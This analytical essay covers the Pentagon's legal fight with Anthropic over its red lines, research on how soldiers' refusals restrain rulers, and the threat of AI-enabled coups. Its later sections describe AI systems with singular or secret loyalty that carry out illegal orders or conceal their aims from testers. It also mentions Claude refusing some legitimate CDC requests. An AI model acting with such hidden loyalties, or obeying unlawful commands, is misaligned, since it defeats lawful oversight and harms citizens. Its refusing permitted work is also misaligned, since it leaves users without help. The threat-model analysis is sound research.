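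Michael gave the formal justification later, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had asked for an approval role in operations, had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. The claim about an approval role referred to a meeting in December, when Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander might well think that having to call a supplier during an operation gave the supplier a veto.

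On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company received the notices the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI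 during a war, in this case with Iran. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in that war even after the talks collapsed.

### The two statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks through computer equipment made around the world. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. It covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

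The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation.

A chip maker that hides a switch in its chips for a foreign intelligence service is a risk under both statutes. A developer that openly refuses to let its model direct fully autonomous weapons is hardly an adversary trying to subvert anything. But the D.C. Circuit's decision depended largely on whether a developer "manipulates" its model by training it not to do certain things.

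### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled that the designation under § 3252 was unlawful. She found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure, and that it had no reasonable basis for its decision. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went even further beyond the statute, because § 3252 does not let a secretary tell contractors whom they may do business with outside sensitive systems. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to be heard before being penalized.

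Lin's finding on free speech is more controversial. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the penalties anyway. Lin relied on Hegseth's denunciation of the company's "arrogance" and on Michael's complaints about the press. She also relied on the timing, since Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public.

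The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the penalties came only after it refused the contract term. That is a reasonable point, but Lin answered that the same restrictions had been in place for about two years while the Pentagon granted the company security clearances and praised its work. Lin also noted that the government's lawyers now said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model even if it had signed. If that fear was a reason for the penalties, the refusal alone could not explain them.

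The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the social media announcements, which came before any written assessment of the risk. It would be weaker for an ordinary decision to stop buying Claude, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a developer manipulates a model's design by training restrictions into it, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

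Anthropic argued that it cannot switch off or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority accepted this but answered that Anthropic decides how each new version behaves and that the Pentagon cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" rather than investigate every use of Claude by every contractor. The Pentagon had not given the notice that § 4713 normally requires, but the majority considered this harmless because Anthropic was later able to make its case and Hegseth still refused to reconsider.

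This reasoning applies well beyond the red lines. The restrictions Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms, but the majority relied on the company's ability to build limits into the model itself. A developer could therefore count as a supply-chain risk because of what it might train into its next model, even if it cannot interfere with the current one. An analysis in the National Law Review warns that the same logic could apply to any software company that can push updates to its customers or cut off those who do not pay.

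Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should apply only to acts that are similarly subversive or deceptive. On her reading, the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

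The majority is right that Congress chose broader words in 2018. Replacing "adversary" with "any person" means that the government need not prove that a supplier is an enemy. But the change broadens who can pose a risk, not necessarily which acts count as a risk. If every design choice were manipulation, the statute would hardly need to mention sabotage, so Henderson's reading seems better to me. The majority does have some support from "extract data", also in the list, which does not always imply malice.

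The courts disagreed about supply-chain risk because they were applying different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252. They also disagreed about retaliation, which the difference in statutes does not explain. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of the rejected contract term, not Anthropic's public statements, and cited the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating after Amodei had published his views. Lin had also considered the continued talks, and concluded that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin's case included the social-media announcements and the ban on all business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which is easier to explain as a contract dispute.

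### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon has a serious argument that does not depend on Anthropic's motives. If staff officers were using a model to assign drones and supplies during a battle, and a new version refused part of the work because of how the developer trained it, people could die because of the delay. A similar problem occurred on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency. Anthropic helped to fix the problem and nobody suspected malice, but soldiers under fire may not be able to wait for a fix.

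The Pentagon may also struggle to find such limits in advance. According to ABC News, government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Anthropic could reply that an installed model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each version before use. This addresses the fear that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation, but it is less reassuring about later versions, because no test can cover everything soldiers might ask of a model.

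However, every developer's models are opaque, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than the others. Anthropic differed mainly in openly telling the Pentagon what it would not allow. If the Pentagon punishes suppliers for announcing their limits, the next supplier has a reason to keep quiet about its own, and commanders may discover those limits at a worse time.

The argument is also a stronger reason to end a contract than to make a designation. The Pentagon's best reply is that cancelling its own contract would not have been enough, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military. That is a reason to keep Claude out of those products, but not to forbid contractors to use it for unrelated business.

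### After the rulings

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic complained that the majority had turned a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

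The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to accept if the ruling covers ordinary software updates. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

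For now, both rulings stand. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under § 3252, but the designation under § 4713 still lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Other federal agencies may use it. The Pentagon has asked contractors to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products and set a September 30 deadline for ending all activities involving the company, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It is unclear whether the ban covers a contractor's payroll software that runs on Claude, so some firms may drop Anthropic altogether.

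The break is only partial. Michael said on November 20 that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". But in the spring, the government discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it.

### What the courts did not decide

Neither court decided whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful. Lin could rule for Anthropic without endorsing its red lines, and the D.C. Circuit could rule against the company without finding that the Pentagon may use such weapons. The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't specify which uses are lawful.

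The courts also did not decide whether the government can compel a developer to build these weapons. Excluding a supplier is different from forcing it to work, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. If a president did use it, judges might have to distinguish an order to deliver a model Anthropic already sells, but without the contractual restrictions, from an order to have its engineers train a new model to select targets. The second order looks harder to justify as merely giving the government priority, since Anthropic does not sell such a model to anyone.

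### How long a red line can hold

Anthropic has kept its two restrictions in the nearly nine months since the ultimatum, but it had already given up most of the others during the negotiations. It could afford to resist because most of its business is outside defence. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Yet Adevărul reports that on November 19 it raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing, at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. A small company that earned most of its income from the Pentagon might have had to give in before the deadline.

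The red line has done much less to keep AI out of weapons. The Pentagon had a replacement within hours and has since moved most of its classified AI work elsewhere. The switch shows that one company's refusal cannot deprive the Pentagon of capable models while competitors will sell them. It does not prove that a language model now directs fully autonomous weapons, because OpenAI and Google also state limits on such weapons, though weaker than Anthropic's.

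Because of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that rejects an "any lawful use" term now risks losing sales to the Pentagon's contractors as well as to the Pentagon itself. Some companies may respond by never announcing a red line, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

A joint refusal by the leading AI developers would be harder for the Pentagon to overcome. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies signed contracts with the Pentagon. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had many other vendors. He would have had to accept the limits, use weaker or openly available models, or test in court whether the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a developer to drop its restrictions.

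## How the need for willing soldiers and police restrains rulers

A ruler whose soldiers refuse to shoot needs replacements who are armed, nearby and willing, and a crowd may already be outside the palace. Replacing a supplier is easier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon had another supplier within hours.

Suppose a president wants soldiers to clear a square full of protesters. The defence minister has to issue the order, a general picks the units, staff officers arrange trucks and ammunition, colonels brief their men, and a few hundred soldiers have to fire. Any of these people can refuse, though many who object will do something less dangerous, such as asking for the order in writing, driving slowly, warning a friend in the opposition or aiming over people's heads. The president can pay soldiers well, persuade them that the protesters are traitors or threaten them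 with prison. But well-paid soldiers expect to stay well paid, the president can't openly act in ways that contradict the story told to the soldiers, and threats work only if other armed people are willing to carry them out.

In a long chain of command, somebody will probably refuse. If 50 officers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 per cent. But on average only two or three would refuse, and the ruler can replace them with their deputies. The ruler is in greater danger if refusal spreads.

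In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a riot to show that small differences between people can determine whether a whole group acts. Applied to soldiers, his example has 100 men. One would refuse an order alone, another would refuse once one comrade had, another once two had, and so on up to 99. The first refusal sets off the next, until all 100 refuse. But if the man who was waiting for one comrade waits for two instead, only the first man refuses. The two groups hold almost identical opinions, so a ruler could hardly predict which would obey. Prediction is even harder if people hide what they think. Waging Nonviolence (2026) describes how Soviet citizens hid their true loyalties for fear of punishment, and how large numbers can suddenly withdraw their support once a repressive government looks weak.

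### Why officers back the side they expect to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh applied similar reasoning to military coups in *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as everyone else. Other scholars had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins.

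An officer's convictions against a coup raise the chance of success he needs to see before he joins it. Suppose he loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and another *m* points if he joins against his convictions. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, he expects to lose 10(1 − *p*) + *m* by joining and 10*p* by staying loyal, so he joins if *p* is greater than 0.5 + *m*/20. An officer without convictions (*m* = 0) joins whenever success looks more likely than not. If *m* is 4, an officer joins only when the chance is above 70 per cent, and if *m* is 10 or more, he never joins. The calculation leaves out who would govern better because one officer's choice hardly affects who wins.

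Plotters therefore try to raise everyone's estimate of *p* at once. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh relies on the idea of common knowledge, which is something that all the officers know and know that the others know. Plotters often seize the radio station early because a broadcast can create common knowledge in a way that a private rumour cannot. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters gather the top commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others have agreed. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, as long as they did not know this about each other.

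Singh's account also explains why coups seldom kill many people. Officers told him that they would not sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, so the side that seems to be losing usually gives up. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that several coups have failed even though the plotters captured the national broadcaster, as in Turkey in 2016. The Turkish case is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because President Erdogan appeared on a private channel by video call that night and everyone could see that he was free. A failed coup in Ghana in 1967 is a better counterexample. The plotters controlled most of the information people received, but mid-level officers loyal to the government, who had a high *m* in the calculation, arrested them anyway.

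The same logic usually protects a government. Soldiers who despise their president still obey if they expect their colleagues to arrest anyone who doesn't. A president who attempts an executive coup, in which a leader already in office seizes unlawful power, starts with this advantage because everyone expects everyone else to obey him.

### What rulers pay their armies

A ruler who can rely on the army still has to worry that it could remove him. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, explains that police and internal security agencies handle most everyday repression but lack the people, equipment or training to suppress an uprising of tens of thousands. A dictator needs soldiers for that, and the weapons and privileges that let them crush an uprising also let them overthrow him.

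Tunisia's rulers kept their army weak. They gave it little equipment, barred its members from the ruling party and controlled officers' promotions themselves. This kept the army out of politics for decades, but when protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11, the army had little reason to save President Ben Ali. According to Svolik, the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, defied an order to help the police, though Tunisians have since disputed whether Ben Ali gave it.

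Cuba's governments in the 1930s needed the army to keep order, so they could refuse it almost nothing. In 1936, when President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill to expand the army's role in rural schools, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him.

When a ruler needs the army somewhat but not desperately, the two sides bargain through threats. Soldiers hint at a coup to win concessions, and governments defy them to find out whether they mean it. In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) gives the example of Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's elected prime minister. In 1998, while Sharif was popular, he forced the army chief to resign. A year later, after his popularity had faded, he tried to dismiss the next chief and lost power in a coup. Svolik predicts that soldiers intervene most often when the threat of mass unrest is moderate, and reports data on military interventions that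 support this.

Rulers who rely on secret police still face this problem. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a formal model by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, shows how the agencies that stop opponents from organizing can also extract concessions from rulers through political influence and corruption.

Rulers try to reduce the risk of a coup by making one harder to organize. Some divide their forces into rival branches, but that can make the forces less dependable in an uprising. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had used a broad set of measures to prevent coups. Dividing forces to prevent coups affects defection differently from dividing them by specialized task, because these divisions change the forces' view of who is likely to win, according to Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections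 More or Less Likely?*, which summarizes a study by Dworschak (2020).

Some rulers recruit from groups that would suffer if the government fell. Saddam Hussein staffed Iraq's internal security services largely with people from his home town, and Muammar Qaddafi gave Libya's most sensitive posts to relatives and fellow tribesmen. In Syria, the Assad family favoured Alawites, members of their own religious minority. Svolik suggests that Alawite officers had reason to keep fighting because they feared that all Alawites would fall with the regime. They fought for years, but in late 2024 the Syrian army collapsed within two weeks of the start of a rebel offensive. A shared background made soldiers more willing to kill for the regime, but it did not keep them fighting once they expected to lose.

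### How much defections matter

The best-known statistics on mass protest come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win a territory's independence. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of its end and had a visible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones succeeded. The study recorded defections only where obedience in the security forces broke down on a large scale.

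They then used regression to estimate how defections changed the odds of success relative to failure, holding constant factors such as the country's level of democracy and foreign support. Across the 234 campaigns that governments met with violence, defections multiplied these odds by 4.4. In separate analyses, the figure was 46.5 for 94 nonviolent campaigns and 2.1 for 173 violent ones, though the estimate for violent campaigns was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

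Stephan and Chenoweth describe the middle figure, 46.5, as making success forty-six times more likely. This overstates the effect, because the figure multiplies the odds of success rather than the probability. If a campaign without defections has a one in five chance of succeeding, its odds are 1 to 4. Leaving partial successes aside, multiplying those odds by 46.5 gives a probability of about 92 per cent, between four and five times as high. Their later book reports a smaller effect, with defections raising the probability of success by 60 per cent, according to E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

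However, large-scale defections occurred in only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns in the 2008 article, so almost half won without one. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected peaceful protest to cause more defections than armed revolt, but the difference was not statistically significant, possibly because their measure combined different kinds of disloyalty. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated them and found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and switching sides were more common during violent campaigns. It seems that soldiers facing an unarmed crowd more often do their job badly than join the protesters.

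None of this establishes that defections cause movements to win. Suppose 40 of 100 protest movements are going to win whatever the army does. In 30 of those 40, officers see the end coming and change sides on the last day, while no officer defects from a government that is going to survive. All 30 movements with defections would have won, compared with only 10 of the other 70, even though the defections changed nothing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their method cannot establish cause, because it does not account for the order of events, and they count defections right up to a campaign's end. Singh's account makes this problem more serious, since it predicts that officers will abandon a government they expect to lose.

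Researchers also disagree about whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the analysis from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign could, on average, overturn the main result. Such campaigns are probably missing from the data, because a peaceful movement crushed by police in its first week rarely makes the news abroad. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argue that the book misreported some results and that the rest do not hold under reasonable changes to the model. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

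The missing campaigns are less of a problem for the finding about defections. Movements that the police crushed at once would usually count as failures without defections, so adding them would strengthen the statistical link between defection and success. But it would also show that security forces obey more often than the existing data suggest.

### Beijing, Moscow and Seoul

In May 1989, China's leaders decided to send the army against the protesters occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. Residents blocked the first columns, and many soldiers turned back without using force. The leaders then brought in well over 100,000 troops from several parts of the country. On the night of June 3, soldiers shot their way through the crowds and killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates.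 Xu's army was among the units that fired, under another commander, and a military court sent Xu to prison.

Xu's refusal did not spread. The leaders had two weeks to contain it, during which they could replace him, keep troops away from the protesters and choose among units from different regions. Some of those units still faltered. When angry residents surrounded the 28th Group Army, it stopped and abandoned vehicles. But a government that can call on many units needs only some of them to fire, as long as the rest don't fight on the other side.

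Two years later, in August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB (the security service) joined other senior officials in a coup, detaining President Mikhail Gorbachev and sending tanks into Moscow. The plotters commanded the army and police, so they began with far more force than their opponents. The Strategy Bridge calls the coup's failure a puzzle because all the high-level officers supported it. That slightly overstates the support, since the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, urged the defence minister to withdraw.

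Singh attributes the failure of the 1991 Soviet coup to the plotters' bad messaging. The man who claimed to be acting president had visibly shaking hands at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying the plotters from the top of a tank. Tens of thousands of people stood outside Yeltsin's headquarters. Commanders of the elite units that were supposed to storm the building hesitated, and the troops left Moscow on the third day. It is hard to say whether the commanders were more afraid of a massacre or of ending up on the losing side, since both were reasons to wait. But they hesitated before the outcome was clear, so they were not just reacting to a victory Yeltsin had already won.

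South Korea's case is the closest to an executive coup in an established democracy. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and a military decree banned all political activity, including parliament's. The constitution allows a majority in the National Assembly to end martial law, so whoever controlled the chamber could decide the outcome. Police blocked the gates. Special forces came by helicopter and broke windows to get in, but they arrived about 40 minutes late because a colonel who controlled the airspace held up their clearance. Meanwhile, lawmakers climbed over fences, and their staff piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 a.m., the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

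The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon ordered him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not carry out the order. Another officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, said he told reinforcements to stop before they reached the building. These accounts call for some caution, because officers facing investigation had an interest in appearing reluctant, and Yoon denied giving the order. But when the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that he had given the order, and it credited the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police with making the vote possible. This fits the events of the night, when hundreds of elite troops reached the building but neither fired a shot nor stopped the vote.

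Hardly anyone in Seoul mutinied. Many soldiers and police did only part of what their superiors wanted, and did it slowly, the kind of shirking that Dahl and colleagues associate with unarmed protest. The delay mattered because it gave the Assembly time to hold a lawful vote on live television, after which every officer knew that every other officer had seen the result. Protesters in Beijing gained two weeks, but no independent parliament or court could use the time.

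### How strong the restraint is

Armies have often obeyed orders to kill civilians. In November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. Stephan and Chenoweth call the massacre a turning point, because footage of it caused worldwide outrage and the Timorese began to seek allies among Indonesians. But East Timor did not vote on independence until eight years later, after Indonesia's dictator had fallen. Stephan and Chenoweth note that nonviolent movements may have less influence when religion, language or culture separates them from their opponents, as they did in East Timor.

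Rulers can also bring in foreign soldiers, who have fewer relatives in the crowd and less reason to worry about living beside the victims' families afterwards. When protests threatened Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, 1,200 troops arrived from Saudi Arabia, and Svolik credits them with saving it. But another government usually backs such soldiers, and it may want something in return.

An army that helps protesters by refusing to defend a ruler may have little concern for conscience, and it can also refuse to protect a democracy. The Egyptian army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and kept its privileges. Two years later, after the army had removed his elected successor, security forces broke up a protest camp in Cairo, where Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead.

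These cases include only orders that somebody gave, so they may make the restraint look weaker than it is. A president who expects the army to refuse will usually not give the order, and no dataset records such a case. This deterrence may be the main way the restraint works in established democracies. Davidson considers it very hard for an American president to get the military's help with an executive coup, because its members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. That expectation also helps prevent a coup, because an officer who believes that nobody else will go along has little to gain by obeying an illegal order.

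The restraint therefore seems strongest where soldiers come from the same population as the people they are ordered to act against, the order is plainly illegal, and a court or parliament can give them lawful orders to follow instead. It is much weaker when the targets are a minority that most soldiers fear or despise, and weaker still when a ruler has weeks to find obedient units. It seldom stops a ruler from killing small numbers of people, because that takes only a few dozen willing men.

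This dependence on soldiers has also brought down many governments. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a finding that almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved the military. Elected governments have faced coups too. By Singh's count, reported in Lawfare, 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 per cent in Latin America had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, coups have since become much rarer, but an army that has carried out a successful one is more likely to try again.

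The best argument for wanting rulers to depend less on their soldiers is that automated forces might make military coups rarer by leaving generals with fewer troops to command. That would benefit an elected government threatened by its own army. But a dictator could also stop bargaining with his soldiers if he no longer had to fear them.

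## How automated force could help a government seize or keep power

A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would no longer need to pay, persuade or frighten them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. The AI they describe would outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and could control robots capable of replacing soldiers and labourers. They acknowledge that it would have to be far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote.

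### The argument, premise by premise

The argument rests on six premises:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and workers.
2. AI will become able to do the work of most of these people.
3. Governments and armed forces will use such AI on a large scale.
4. A few people will control it, because it obeys them openly, because it obeys them secretly, or because nobody else has anything as good.
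5. Some of those people will want more power than the law gives them.
6. Nobody else will stop them in time.

The failures in Moscow and Seoul support the premise about cooperation. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, which leaves little doubt that some people want unlawful power. The other four premises are forecasts. Armies have begun to use machines that select targets, but these work alongside soldiers, and nobody is known to have tried to take over a country with them.

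Governments could adopt autonomous weapons on a large scale for ordinary military reasons. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the American Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones at a fraction of the cost of traditional aircraft, and planners worry about jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A government that acquires such weapons to fight a foreign enemy could also gain the means to suppress its own people, and a later government could use them for that purpose.

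Automated force could help someone seize power even if only part of the army were automated. Forethought points out that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both succeeded because other forces did not step in. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need the loyalty of only a tenth of the military's AI systems if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A developer might well program machines to wait when orders conflict, because waiting sounds safe.

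When the interviewer asked how likely such a coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". To explain it, he supposed that two of the necessary steps each had about a 40 per cent chance, which would give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a president or a company might attempt it. The figure reflects how seriously he takes the danger, but there is no record of similar events to calculate it from.

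### How a few people could control the machines

An AI system has singular loyalty if it puts obedience to one person or a small group ahead of the law. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival grows. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

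Military AI has so far followed instructions, and human operators have been responsible for checking that those instructions are lawful. If an army removes the operators and changes nothing else, the weapons will carry out the orders of whoever is in command, lawful or not. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A president could even present the change as a continuation of existing practice, since drones have never had a built-in check on whether a mission is lawful.

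Forethought expects lawmakers and the public to press for machines that follow the law. But it is hard to specify what a machine should do when the president and parliament each accuse the other of acting illegally. If the machine always obeys the supreme court, the judges could stage a coup. If it interprets the law itself, a president could use a capable AI adviser to search for a legal argument that the machine would accept, even if human officers would find it absurd.

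A system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution but serves someone else. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims in simple ways, though testers can still detect this fairly easily. Secret loyalty matters most to people without a lawful claim to command an army, such as a company executive, a foreign government or an official outside the chain of command. A president can demand obedience openly and has less reason to risk exposure. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a company might have to worry that a new testing method would reveal the deception five years later.

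He also doubts that a company could easily spread its influence through a whole army. The army would probably have hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment, and contractors and security staff would review the designs. But if one company's AI were much better than everyone else's, contractors might all use it to design their weapons, and few outsiders would be able to check its work. Amodei counts AI companies among the possible culprits and recalls that the East India Company once took on some functions of a state.

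Exclusive access means that a few people have much more powerful AI than their opponents. They could use it to plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in a constitution or break into an army's computers. Forethought expects access to narrow because fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced AI, and because their leaders, or senior officials, will use versions that they withhold from employees and the public.

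Evidence is mixed on whether fewer companies will lead AI development. Forethought reported that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions, and that the cost of developing leading models was growing 2.5-fold each year. But it also reported that the computing power needed to reach a given level was falling by two-thirds each year, so groups with less money could often catch up in one or two years. More than twenty groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020. Whether a one-year lead would be enough to overpower a state depends on how much AI improves during that year. Forethought thinks AI might speed up its own development so much that even a lead of a few months would matter. This is one of the most uncertain parts of the argument.

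Exclusive access could be dangerous even if the army had no autonomous weapons. A group with superhuman AI might design weapons and build them in automated factories before anybody noticed. Davidson told AXRP that this route depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI. A president who openly asks for obedient drones does not need AI that advanced, so singular loyalty is the most pressing of these dangers when the threat comes from a government.

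### Which outcomes need armed machines

In an executive coup, armed machines would be most useful in the first few hours after the leader openly breaks with the constitution, for example by dissolving parliament. In Seoul, robots under the president's direct control might have reached the chamber before the vote and kept its doors shut. Drones alone might have frightened people away from the gates but could not have carried anyone out of the building.

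A leader can also seize power without fully autonomous weapons. In one scenario in Forethought's report, a head of state uses exclusive access to AI to win elections by a landslide, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. He stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can resist him.

A leader who gradually erodes elections and courts needs surveillance and obedient administrators more than weapons. Such a leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters, and each step may look legal. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could make this kind of takeover easier by letting governments use powers that they often lack the staff to use.

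A ban on armed drones would not stop a government from using AI against its own people in other ways. Suppose a tax office has enough inspectors for 2,000 thorough audits a year. If the president wanted it to audit 5,000 businesses that give money to the opposition, it would have to abandon its normal work for two and a half years. Hundreds of inspectors would notice the pattern, and one might tell a newspaper. With software that could audit every business, the office would no longer need more inspectors, and a few officials could decide which results to pursue. Amodei adds that AI could infer the most private details of people's lives from information that is already widely available.

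A regime already in power also depends mainly on unarmed systems to sustain repression. The research reviewed in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) suggests that authoritarian rulers last by combining subtle manipulation with repression that targets opponents before they can act. If the police can find a protest's organizers while the group is still small, they may never face a crowd. Armed machines become important if this fails and the crowd is too large for the police. In Svolik's account, this is when dictators have to call in the army.

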